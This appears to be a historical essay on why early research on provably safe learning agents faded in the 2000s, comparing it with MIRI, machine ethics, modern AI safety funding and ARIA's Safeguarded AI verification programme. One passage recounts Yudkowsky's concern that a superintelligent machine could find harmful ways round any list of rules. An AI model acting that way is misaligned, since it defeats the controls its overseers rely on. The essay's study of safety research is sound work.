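Sociologists have studied why some new research programmes establish themselves and others don't. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, define a movement as people who organise behind a more or less coherent programme that challenges accepted practice in their discipline. An interview by Muehlhauser (2014), *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, summarises their four propositions:

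- A movement is more likely to arise when high-status researchers object to the main ideas of the day.
- It is more likely to succeed if its members can get resources such as funding, jobs, equipment and prestige.
- It also needs places where its members have sustained contact with potential recruits.
- Its members must present their ideas in a way that appeals to the concerns of people already in the discipline.

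In the interview, Frickel says the ideas that win in science have champions who build networks and alliances. He thinks the belief that the best new ideas drive science is largely mistaken.

The propositions about resources, recruits and presentation match the explanations about money, students and names. The proposition about status fits less well, because safe learning had respected supporters. Barto co-wrote a well-known textbook on reinforcement learning. Gordon led the Naval Research Laboratory's Adaptive Systems Group in 1999 and 2000 and was an associate editor of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* until 2002.

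The definition of a movement fits less well. Gordon presented her work as combining machine learning and verification, and she attacked neither. The logic-based paper at the 2002 symposium did attack reinforcement learning, but nobody is known to have organised a campaign around it. Researchers who are content with their home disciplines have little reason to found a new one. The theory is therefore better at explaining why a challenge fails than why several compatible projects never joined together. Muehlhauser also describes the propositions as a starting point, since they do not come from a comprehensive study of movements.

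### Few learning agents were in use

If a lack of users held the research back, work should have lasted longest where a learning system was closest to practical use. NASA's experience fits this. The agency flew a learning controller on a crewed F-15 in 2006, and its researchers were still working on certification two years later.

Gordon had to point to future uses for her method, none of which had a customer yet. She suggested data-mining agents that must stay within secure networks, factories that keep running when equipment fails, and unmanned laboratories in orbit, which the Universities Space Research Association was discussing at the time.

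Other agent researchers had trouble finding customers. *Impact for Agents* (Wagner, Gasser and colleagues, 2005) gave five personal views on why commercial use had not kept up with research. Tom Wagner, then a programme manager at DARPA, warned that "autonomy" could be a frightening word. For critical applications, he advised researchers to keep a person in charge and think of the product as "decision support". Todd Carrico, a former DARPA manager who ran an agent software company, also recommended that agents gather information and leave decisions to people.

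Fear of autonomous agents did not create demand for proofs about learning, partly because a designer could reassure customers by giving the agent less to decide or by not letting it learn. Two projects took these approaches and needed no such proof. NASA's Remote Agent flew with fixed models, and the improved version of Electric Elves took decisions away from its learned rules.

There are two good objections to this explanation. First, the lack of guarantees may have caused the lack of users. Jacklin thought that airlines had no learning controllers because nobody could certify them. Second, research can flourish without users. Work on safe reinforcement learning continued throughout the 2000s, even though its best-known methods had mostly run in simulations.

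### Agent research was still growing

Agent research in general seems to have kept growing in the early 2000s, so safe learning did not simply decline along with it. *A Perspective on Software Agents Research* lists three major conferences on agents that first met in 1995, 1996 and 1997. AAMAS, the main conference, began in 2002 as a merger of three earlier meetings. In describing the spring 2002 symposium *Collaborative Learning Agents*, AAAI (2002) mentioned optimism that widely applicable solutions to large, distributed problems were close. In 2005, Wagner and colleagues still wrote of "tremendous growth on the research front".

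The complaint at the time was that agents were little used. In *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?* (2007), James Hendler, the editor of the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, wrote that there had been plenty of research and talk about agents but few real implementations. Several readers answered in the next issue. *The Agents Are All Busy Doing Stuff!* (McBurney and Luck, 2007) replied that agent technologies were everywhere.

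The two sides may have been counting different things. Two years earlier, Luck had listed agent systems that routed oil tankers, helped make the film *The Two Towers* and worked on a DaimlerChrysler factory floor. He admitted that each showed the value of only one kind of agent technology. Les Gasser, one of his co-authors, pointed out that web services and smart networks achieved many of the same goals without drawing on agent research. But even a generous count of agents does not show demand for safe learning, because a program can count as an agent without ever changing its plan.

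The decline in agent research came too late to explain why the safety meetings had dropped learning by 2006. Dignum and Dignum (2020), in *Agents are Dead. Long live Agents!*, report that activity had fallen in recent years on agent programming languages, design methods and applications. They blame the lack of software that outsiders could easily use, and models that left out essential parts of real problems. For example, agent designs seemed ideal for video game characters but did not deal with how to move a body.

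Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues (2025), in *Fetch.ai*, give four reasons why few people adopted the agents of that period:

- Users could not tell an agent everything they wanted.
- Programs were poor at understanding ordinary language.
- Personal computers and handheld devices were too weak to run the necessary AI.
- Agent software did not fit in with the tools that programmers already used.

Three of the paper's five authors work for Fetch.ai, whose agent platform the paper presents as a solution. That is a reason to treat their point about programmers' tools with caution, though Dignum and Dignum independently make a similar criticism.

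The difficulty of stating preferences matters most for safe learning. Wooldridge and colleagues imagine a traveller who needs to get from London to Delhi. A human assistant would know not to save £10 by booking a nine-hour stop in Moscow, but the traveller might never think to tell a program this. Gordon's method had the same weakness because it could protect only the properties that somebody had written down, and better model checking would not have changed that.

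### Gordon's topics changed with her grants

Budget cuts came too late to have ended most of the early work, but a sponsor can also influence research by choosing what to fund. Gordon's CV, published under the name Spears, shows how her projects changed. These are her main grants on agents, learning and security, with her university's share where several institutions took part.

| Dates | Sponsor | Project | Amount |
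|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years 1999–2001 | Office of Naval Research | "Semantic Consistency" in computer security | $120,000 a year |
| Fiscal years 2000–2001 | Naval Research Laboratory | General funding | $150,000, then $100,000 |
| Fiscal year 2001 | Office of Naval Research | "Artificial Physics" | $260,000 |
| 2004–2005 | DARPA | Surveillance by groups of agents | $115,000 |
| 2004–2007 | Office of Naval Research | Detecting misuse of computer networks | $262,000 |
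| 2005–2006 | NSF | Robots that trace chemical plumes | $100,000 |
| 2006–2008 | DARPA | Generalized Integrated Learning Architecture (GILA) | $550,000 |

While Gordon worked on reverification, she had general laboratory funding and a share of a security project. After she moved to the University of Wyoming in 2001, none of her grants was for reverification. Her grants and papers were mostly about robot swarms, plume tracing and network security.

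Gordon returned to safe learning when a sponsor had a use for it. GILA, led by Lockheed Martin, was a DARPA project on software that learns to solve complex problems from demonstrations, with airspace management as one application. In 2007 she co-authored "Learning constraints via demonstration for safe planning". A 2008 paper was about inferring safety constraints and using them to guide a group of planning programs. By October 2009 she had a paper under review on the "learning and verification of safety parameters" for preventing conflicts in airspace. Her CV still listed safe learning as a main research interest, so she had not abandoned the subject when she turned to swarms.

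This is the clearest evidence for any of the six explanations, because the grants and papers have dates and the change went in both directions. It does not prove that money caused the change. Gordon was already working on artificial physics in 1999, when a paper on it won an award from her laboratory, so she may have applied for grants on subjects she already preferred. The CV lists only successful applications, so it is unclear whether she sought funding for reverification after 2001.

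NASA's work on flight controllers supports the same explanation, because a programme on damaged aircraft needed research on learning and kept funding it. Safe reinforcement learning fits less well, because it continued without a known mission or dedicated programme. Perhaps it lasted because reinforcement learning researchers could write a paper on risk and then go back to other topics.

### Students went where the grants were

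Government laboratories give researchers few chances to train successors. Gordon's CV lists no students she advised during her 15 years at the Naval Research Laboratory. At Wyoming, she advised one doctoral and five master's students who completed their degrees. Grants supported at least five of the six, on subjects including plume tracing and network intrusion. Only Antons Rebguns, a master's student on the GILA project, is known to have worked on learning and safety.

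A programme on another subject shows how much research dedicated funding could produce. Gordon helped design an Air Force university programme on secure and robust distributed infrastructures, which began in 2001. According to her CV, it led to three doctoral theses, three master's theses and many publications. No sponsor is known to have run a similar programme on safe learning at that time.

These facts fit Frickel and Gross's proposition about recruits, but access to a university was not enough to sustain the work. Perkins was a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts, and his project with Barto still ended soon after his thesis. Safe reinforcement learning also gained researchers, such as Geibel and Hans, who had no known connection to that project. People can join a subject by reading about it, without training under its founders.

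A shortage of students also explains little by itself, because a field that attracts no newcomers has by definition failed to last. Gordon's students went where there was money to support them, so in her case the shortage resulted at least partly from how sponsors spent their money.

### The groups never compared their methods

Each early group chose its own tests. Gordon used random plans and an imaginary Mars mission, Perkins and Barto used a pendulum and a robot arm, and NASA used an F-15. As a result, no one could tell which method gave the most safety for the least loss of performance. Comparison was easier within safe reinforcement learning, where Geibel and Wysotzki could run Neuneier and Mihatsch's method on their own water tank and show why it failed there.

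A single benchmark could in principle have tested both Gordon's methods and Perkins and Barto's. Dividing the pendulum's movement into 100 angles and 100 speeds would have given 10,000 states, far fewer than the 91,125 joint states in Gordon's larger test. After each learning step, her model checker could have checked for violations of a rule such as "never exceed this speed", while Perkins and Barto's agent kept to its safe controllers. A real pendulum moves smoothly, however, so a proof about the grid would apply to it only if the model allowed for every movement between grid points.

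The groups had the contacts to arrange such a test. Gordon was on the organising committees of the 2002 symposium and the first two FAABS workshops, so the two circles were closer than their lists of editors suggest. But contact did not lead to joint research. Gordon wrote a paper in 1999 with Oleg Sokolsky, whose incremental model checker she later cited, but her CV does not list Perkins, Barto, Jacklin or Schumann as co-authors.

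It is less clear that the lack of a benchmark did lasting harm. The groups had different practical problems, and a test that suited an aircraft might have been useless for a softbot. The larger field of agent research also survived similar divisions. Dignum and Dignum complain that it still had no common basic model and that work across the three areas that merged to form AAMAS had never really taken off, but the conference was still running 18 years after the merger.

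### Neural networks came too late to be the main cause

Gordon's method depends on a table with a row for every state, and many learning systems have no such table. Consider a robot with a very crude camera of 10 by 10 pixels, each either black or white. The camera can produce

2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰

different images. A table with a row for each image would be impossible to store, but a neural network can process such images without one. Somebody could group the images into a few meanings, such as "rock ahead" and "clear path", but a proof about those groups would not cover mistakes in sorting the images.

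This limitation explains why later researchers did not simply reuse reverification, but not why the early work stopped. Gordon left the Naval Research Laboratory in 2001, and learning had almost disappeared from the safety workshops by 2006, several years before neural networks came to dominate AI. Perkins and Barto's work fits this explanation even less well. Their guarantee held however the agent learned, and their own agents already used approximations, yet work on Lyapunov methods in reinforcement learning still lapsed for about 13 years.

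A supporter of this explanation could reply that the limits were already visible in 2000. NASA was using neural networks on the F-15, and Gordon knew that the computation needed for model checking grew exponentially with the number of agents. An ambitious student might reasonably have chosen a method with better prospects. This is plausible, but there is no record of anyone giving it as a reason for leaving.

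The need for verification outlasted the older technology, although new methods had to replace reverification. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has separate sections on defining a system's purpose and on verifying that it works as specified.

### Did the names and the Asimov references do harm?

Gordon alone used several names for her research. She wrote about "well-behaved" agents in 1998, then called them "Asimovian" in 2000 and "APT" (adaptive, predictable and timely) in a paper published in 2001. A 2006 chapter was about "assuring the behavior of adaptive agents", and by 2009 her CV used the phrase "safe learning". A reader who knew only one of these terms would have had trouble finding her other work.

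There is little sign that the science fiction harmed her. A major machine learning conference accepted the 1998 paper, and a respected journal published the Asimovian one, which also won an award from her laboratory. She dropped Asimov from later titles, possibly because the reference had become a burden, but she is not known to have said so. It is also unknown whether any sponsor rejected a proposal because of it.

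The word "agent" may have been a bigger problem. Wagner found that some customers thought they already had agents, others dismissed them as more AI hype, and others had never heard of them. He stopped using the word in some talks and advised researchers to sell a solution instead. A clearer name would not have solved the other problem he warned about, which was that most organisations had no budget line for agent research, or even for AI research.

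The subject did attract some outside interest, but late. In 2006, DARPA invited Gordon to a workshop on "Trustable Deployed Adaptive Systems", a subject very close to hers. The agency announced its Assured Autonomy programme 11 years later. It is not known whether the workshop influenced the programme.

Agent research as a whole had a widely used name, its own journals and a large annual conference, all of which safe learning lacked. Yet it still lost contact with many of the people who later built agents from large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) asks whether these developers are "reinventing the wheel", and *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) urges them to build on the older field's structured and verifiable designs. Wooldridge, who had edited a 2007 journal issue on agent verification with Gordon and two others, describes the newer work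 as largely uninformed by decades of earlier experience.

If this could happen to a field of that size, a better name would probably not have saved reverification from neglect. Safe reinforcement learning may be a counterexample, since it had a plain name and survived. But some of its papers got that name only later, from García and Fernández's survey.

### Ranking the explanations

| Rank | Explanation | What it explains best | What it leaves unexplained |
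|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Money tied to missions | Gordon's changes of topic; NASA's continued work on aircraft | The survival of safe reinforcement learning |
| 2 | Few learning agents in use | Why so few sponsors had a reason to pay | The growth of agent research with few users |
| 3 | Too few students | Why nobody took over when a researcher moved on | Why students did not come |
| 4 | Different methods and no benchmark | Why the groups did not build on each other's results | Why each group could not last separately |
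| 5 | Methods unsuited to large neural networks | Why later researchers did not reuse reverification | Why the early work stopped |
| 6 | Names, advocates and Asimov | Why the literature was hard to find | Why a large field with a clear name was also neglected |

Mission funding is the best-supported explanation because its effects are visible in dated grants and papers. Low demand may be the deeper cause, since sponsors with no learning agents to protect had little reason to fund the subject. It ranks slightly lower because the evidence for it is indirect and other research grew without many users. The evidence against the neural network explanation is firmer, because the early work declined before neural networks rose.

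The effects of money, demand and students cannot be separated in Gordon's case. In the summer of 2001, she changed employer, left her Navy projects and gained access to graduate students within about two months. Her new students then worked on subjects that sponsors wanted. The same thing would have happened if sponsors saw no use for safe learning, if they saw a use but had other priorities, or if Gordon herself preferred to work on swarms.

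It is also hard to separate the effects of names and methods. Each group named its work after its own problem, so different names and different methods arose together. Later researchers would not have cited Gordon's paper if they had never come across it, or if they had found it and decided that finite plans were no use to them.

Frickel told Muehlhauser that people can learn little about the broader forces behind a movement from single case studies, and he called for explicit comparisons. The most useful comparison for separating the effects of money and demand would be with a subject that had a dedicated sponsor long before anyone used its results.

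## Why did other AI safety efforts last?

In 2000, the year Gordon published her main paper on reverification, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which still exists as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It had no advanced learning agents to study and no customers, but donors supported its purpose, so it is a good case for separating the effects of money from those of demand. Three later efforts add to the comparison: machine ethics, AI safety research since 2014, and the British government's Safeguarded AI programme.

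### An institute that needed no learning agents

Two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, funded the institute's start. The institute originally aimed to speed up the development of AI. Within a few years, Yudkowsky had come to believe that a machine much more intelligent than people could endanger humanity, and the institute began working to prevent that.

Its purpose was very different from Gordon's. Her agents had to obey a few rules that a user could write down. Yudkowsky worried about a machine clever enough to find harmful ways round any list of rules, so he wrote about what goals such a machine should have. In 2004 he proposed that it should act on what people would wish for if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody could test this on a real system, and the donors didn't expect anyone to. They were paying to avert a future disaster, so they didn't mind that few learning agents were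 in use.

In its first decade the institute produced mostly essays and book chapters, and nothing comparable to Gordon's timing experiments or Perkins and Barto's theorems. It was much better at finding supporters. From 2006 it ran a public conference, the Singularity Summit, at first with Stanford University and with money from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky's blog posts led to LessWrong, a discussion site that opened in 2009 and brought in readers who later became donors and researchers.

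Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the institute in 2012 and declined to recommend it. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for grant seekers, a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz later grew into Coefficient Giving, now by far the largest funder of AI safety. That funder went on to give MIRI several million dollars. MIRI has outlasted much of its own research programme, having announced in 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research.

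This group survived a decade with little to show other scientists because its donors kept funding it. Their support did not turn its subject into an academic field. In 2010, hardly anyone worked on the subject apart from the institute and a few sympathetic philosophers.

### Machine ethics kept its name

Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines that make ethical choices. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen organised an AAAI symposium on it in November 2005, three years after *Safe Learning Agents*.

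One of their programs, MedEthEx, advised doctors whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to persuade the patient. It learned from cases that ethicists had already judged, using inductive logic programming, which the logic-based paper had recommended in 2002. It produced a rule that a specialist could read and disagree with: the doctor should challenge a decision that is not fully the patient's own if accepting it would cause any harm or lose the patient a great deal of benefit.

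The symposium did not become a regular conference, but its name continued to appear in print, first in a 2006 special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* and then in books, including "Machine Ethics", a 2011 anthology edited by the Andersons. Since 2018, AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery have run a yearly conference on AI, ethics and society, where researchers can also present work on machine ethics, but it covers a much wider subject.

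Machine ethics has stayed small. It probably survived because it is cheap and draws newcomers from outside computer science. A philosopher can write about what a machine ought to do without a robot, a laboratory or a grant. Specialists in verification joined too. In 2016, Michael Fisher, who had taken part in FAABS, and Louise Dennis published work on proving that an autonomous system chooses the least unethical option available.

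Machine ethics had a clear name from the start, which made its literature easy to find. But without much funding, it did not grow into anything like today's AI safety research.

### What has built other fields

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked at how donors had tried to build up young fields. He mainly found that most of the obvious methods have been tried and often work. For academic research, these include workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships, research centres and calls for proposals. Research on safe learning agents had workshops but none of the others.

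Muehlhauser's most detailed case is bioethics. In the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised questions that American doctors mostly did not want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took them up. Foundations and government agencies paid for research centres, one of which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. He estimates that $10–20 million over little more than a decade probably played a major part in transforming medical ethics.

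Luck and timing also helped bioethics. Government commissions and courts soon needed experts, and bioethicists had a textbook ready as more medical schools began to require ethics courses. Muehlhauser quotes figures from Baker's history of the subject. In a 1983 survey of more than 400 American hospitals, 4.3% had an ethics committee. A presidential commission then encouraged hospitals to set them up, and by 1985, 60% had one. None of the 94 medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did.

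Safe learning had no such customer, and the nearest equivalent was the FAA. If the FAA had told manufacturers to produce evidence about learning systems, the manufacturers would have had to hire people who could supply it.

Training also mattered in the application of economics to law, another of Muehlhauser's cases. Its main organiser, Henry Manne, ran courses for professors and judges and raised money for fellowships that sent economics students to law school. Of the 33 fellows, 16 found academic posts. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one of his courses. Gordon is known to have trained only one student in safe learning.

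Muehlhauser also describes two subjects that hardly grew, cryonics (freezing people who have died, in the hope that future medicine can revive them) and molecular nanotechnology (a proposal for tiny machines that build things atom by atom). Advocates of both sought publicity before they had done much technical work and were dismissive of scientists in the nearest established fields, who then shut them out. Cryobiologists, for instance, changed their society's rules to keep cryonics supporters from joining. Muehlhauser is very unsure how much this affected their growth, since the ideas themselves may not work.

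The early safe learning researchers avoided both mistakes. They published technical work in respected journals and were mostly on good terms with researchers in neighbouring fields, but their subject still faded. The Singularity Institute came much closer to making both mistakes, by holding public summits and criticising mainstream AI research, yet it survived. These cases suggest that good relations with other scientists may help a field grow but are neither enough nor strictly necessary for it to last.

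Muehlhauser had a stake in the subject. He ran the institute from 2011 to 2015 and then joined the funder that became Coefficient Giving. He chose his cases partly because they resembled AI safety in mid-2016. He calls his conclusions on every case except bioethics quick and impressionistic.

### From $10 million to more than $1 billion a year

Elon Musk made the first large gift for AI safety research in January 2015, giving $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, the charity behind that year's open letter on robust and beneficial AI. The institute divided about $7 million among 37 research projects. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave $5.5 million in 2016 towards a centre at Berkeley led by Stuart Russell, and pledged $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. By then the leading laboratories were hiring safety researchers, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had come largely from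 staff at Google and OpenAI.

Academic output took longer to grow. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of whether safety research addresses racial harm, counted accepted papers at mainstream AI venues and three specialist ethics venues. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

Some of this increase reflects the growth of AI research as a whole. Judging by the percentages, the venues accepted about 6,800 papers in 2020 and 20,000 in 2025. If safety had kept its 2020 share of 0.5%, there would have been about 100 safety papers in 2025. The other 1,180 or so are due to the growth in safety's share of accepted papers. Some researchers may also have started calling their work "safety" when the word became popular.

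*Whose Safety?* found 97.1% of these papers at the mainstream venues rather than at specialised meetings. Researchers can therefore publish on safety within their own discipline, whereas in 2002 they had to go to a small symposium that met once.

The number of people working on AI safety has also grown, though estimates are rough because they rely on the staff lists of known organisations. About 400 people worked on it full time in 2022. By 2025 there were about 1,100, of whom about 600 did technical research. Fellowships for newcomers may train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

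Spending has increased fastest. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports spending of $168 million on technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Manifund counts the 2025 spending more broadly and compares it with other funders' spending.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
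|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| All 13 funders listed | About $570 million | About $1,850 million |

The totals are approximate because two funders have no figure for 2025 and some money appears twice, as funders also give through one another. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November. Governments add to these sums. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that Britain would invest a further £120 million in its AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models before their release.

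Gordon had trouble finding a sponsor, whereas Coefficient Giving now has more promising projects to fund than people to work on them. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. Its largest safety grant, $160 million, went to a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

### Capable models or patient donors?

Capable models probably caused most of the growth, judging by the dates. Large donors were active from 2015, but in 2020 only one accepted paper in 200 was about safety. The rapid rise came as language models improved and, after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, reached the public. Capable models give researchers something to experiment on. In an afternoon, a student can now test for dangerous behaviour in a system that millions of people use, whereas Gordon had to invent a Mars mission as an example.

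Donors have also responded to the models. Coefficient Giving says it is spending faster mainly because of rapid progress in AI, including programs that write software on their own, and because the leading AI companies' revenue is growing fast.

Having models to study cannot be the whole explanation, however, because AI ethics researchers had the same ones. *Whose Safety?* found that papers on race made up 5–7% of ethics research every year. There were 17 such papers in 2020, which implies about 240 to 340 ethics papers that year. Ethics research therefore grew roughly four- or fivefold, to 1,213 papers by 2025, while safety research grew 38-fold. More generous funding and jobs at AI companies are a likely reason for the difference, though more capable models may also have made people worry more about safety than about other ethical questions.

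Long-standing donors could also expand quickly when the models arrived, because they already had staff, grantees and opinions about what to fund. An earlier edition of the guide to funders, the July *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), points out that nearly all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been involved for a long time. The growing prominence of AI had not yet brought in much money from new donors.

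Most plausibly, donors willing to wait for results kept a small community going, and capable AI models then made it grow. The Singularity Institute's first decade shows roughly what such funding achieved without capable models. There is no equally clear case of capable models without such donors, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

The two causes are becoming harder to separate because the donors' wealth increasingly depends on AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimated the possible next wave of giving at $40 billion a year and tied it to two companies' stock market listings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked what would happen if the value of the leading AI companies fell by 80% within two years. He suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, would suffer large losses.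 One person he consulted replied that safety funding would matter much less then, but that is true only if AI itself stops advancing.

In 2005, safety research at NASA lost funding because its sponsor's priorities suddenly changed. Today's research has many more sponsors, but Coefficient Giving accounts for over half of the 2026 funding expected in Manifund's table, and a crash in AI shares could hurt several of the others at once.

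### Safeguarded AI returns to proof

The current effort that most resembles Gordon's is Safeguarded AI. Its sponsor is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research. The programme has £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's statement of aims as revised in May 2026, sets out how AI could produce software and control systems that come with proofs. In outline:

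1. People and AI agents together write a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings.
2. They write a specification of what counts as acceptable behaviour.
3. AI agents produce the software or controller, along with a certificate, which is evidence that it meets the specification.
4. A small, trusted program checks the certificate.

The AI does the hard work of searching for a proof, and nobody has to trust it, because a faulty certificate fails the check. People do have to trust the model and the specification, so the programme also funds research on how to write and review them. One kind of specification limits the harm that a system may add compared with doing nothing:

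Pr(harm | the system acts) − Pr(harm | it does nothing) ≤ ε

where ε is the extra risk that the user will accept. Weld and Etzioni's planner had a similar starting point, since it was responsible only for new violations.

Some of the certificates are descendants of the Lyapunov function. One type, called a supermartingale, gives each state a number V that is never negative, is at least 1 in every forbidden state, and on average does not rise:

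expected V(next state) ≤ V(current state)

It follows that

Pr(the system ever reaches a forbidden state) ≤ V(starting state)

Suppose V is 0.01 at the start. If 2% of runs reached a forbidden state and stopped there, those runs alone would bring the average of V to at least 0.02, but the average cannot rise above 0.01. The risk is therefore at most 1%. Geibel and Wysotzki could not give this kind of guarantee in advance. It still depends on an accurate model, as Perkins and Barto's did. But designers used to have to find V themselves, whereas now a neural network can be trained to find it and a separate program can check the result. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active work on supermartingales at Birmingham and on the formal certification of AI agents at Oxford.

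The programme has also returned to Gordon's central problem. Ammann wants a store of models and proofs in which many AI agents can work at once, and in which adding a new fact does not require rechecking everything. Gordon's quick checks were meant to avoid a full recheck when a single rule in a plan changed.

Capable models have done more to change this programme's plans than to help it carry them out. ARIA had planned to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation to develop specialised AI for the task. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, cancelled the competition for this funding shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that he expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon, and thought it more likely than not that no team would be worth funding. The money went to the mathematical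 tools instead.

A second change followed in 2026, when ARIA announced on its *Safeguarded AI* web page that the programme would concentrate on cybersecurity. It would drop a planned round of funding for physical applications, which had been expected to include energy networks and clinical trials. The original plan had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but they had. Ammann took over from Dalrymple, who stayed on as an adviser.

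By December 2026, ARIA was accepting proposals on a rolling basis from teams that would use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks what they build. An earlier programme, DARPA's HACMS, set a precedent when its verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA.

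The new focus is less relevant to safe learning. A verified firewall does not normally change itself after release, so proving it correct is closer to checking Remote Agent than to reverifying Gordon's rovers. ARIA's theory projects could still help with agents that learn, but such agents are no longer the programme's main test.

Safeguarded AI is also too young to count as a lasting effort. Ammann lists unanswered questions about who will maintain the tools after 2027 and how to build a community around them. ARIA has made the tools open-source by default, which should at least let others continue the work if ARIA stops funding it.

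### The five tests, and the failures nobody recorded

The same five tests of a lasting field give very different results for these efforts.

| Effort | Recurring meetings | Dedicated funding | New entrants | Cumulative citation | Shared name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early safe learning work, 2000–2008 | Only on broader subjects | Very little | Few, except in safe RL | Mostly within each group | No |
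| Singularity Institute, 2000–2010 | Yes, a public summit from 2006 | Yes, from private donors | Some, largely through blogs | Little in academic journals | Yes, "Friendly AI" |
| Machine ethics, since 2005 | Irregular, later part of wider conferences | Little | Yes, many from philosophy | Yes | Yes |
| AI safety, since 2014 | Yes, mostly at mainstream AI conferences | Yes, over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Yes, in large numbers | Yes | Yes |
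| Safeguarded AI, since 2024 | Too early to say | Yes, £59 million until the end of 2027 | Yes, through open calls | Too early to say | A programme title, not a field |

Only AI safety since 2014 clearly passes all five tests, and only it has had both patient donors and capable models for several years. This fits ranking mission funding and low demand above the other explanations for the early work's decline. The case of machine ethics supports ranking names low among those explanations.

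Five cases are weak evidence, though, especially when four of them are here because they lasted long enough to be noticed. Failed efforts leave fewer records, and people seldom write their histories. Muehlhauser had the same problem because he preferred cases with helpful published histories.

The resulting error can be large. If the founders of 100 new subjects all held workshops and funded fellowships, and 10 of the subjects lasted, a historian might find records of all 10 successes but only 9 of the 90 failures. More than half of those 19 cases succeeded, so the methods would appear to work about five times as often as they really do. Other institutes with loyal donors and no results may have opened around 2000 and closed a few years later, and we can't infer how many from the Singularity Institute's survival.

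Even the two failures that Muehlhauser studied were conspicuous, with famous advocates and public quarrels. Reverification had neither when it faded, and its history survives mainly because Gordon published in a major journal and kept a detailed CV.
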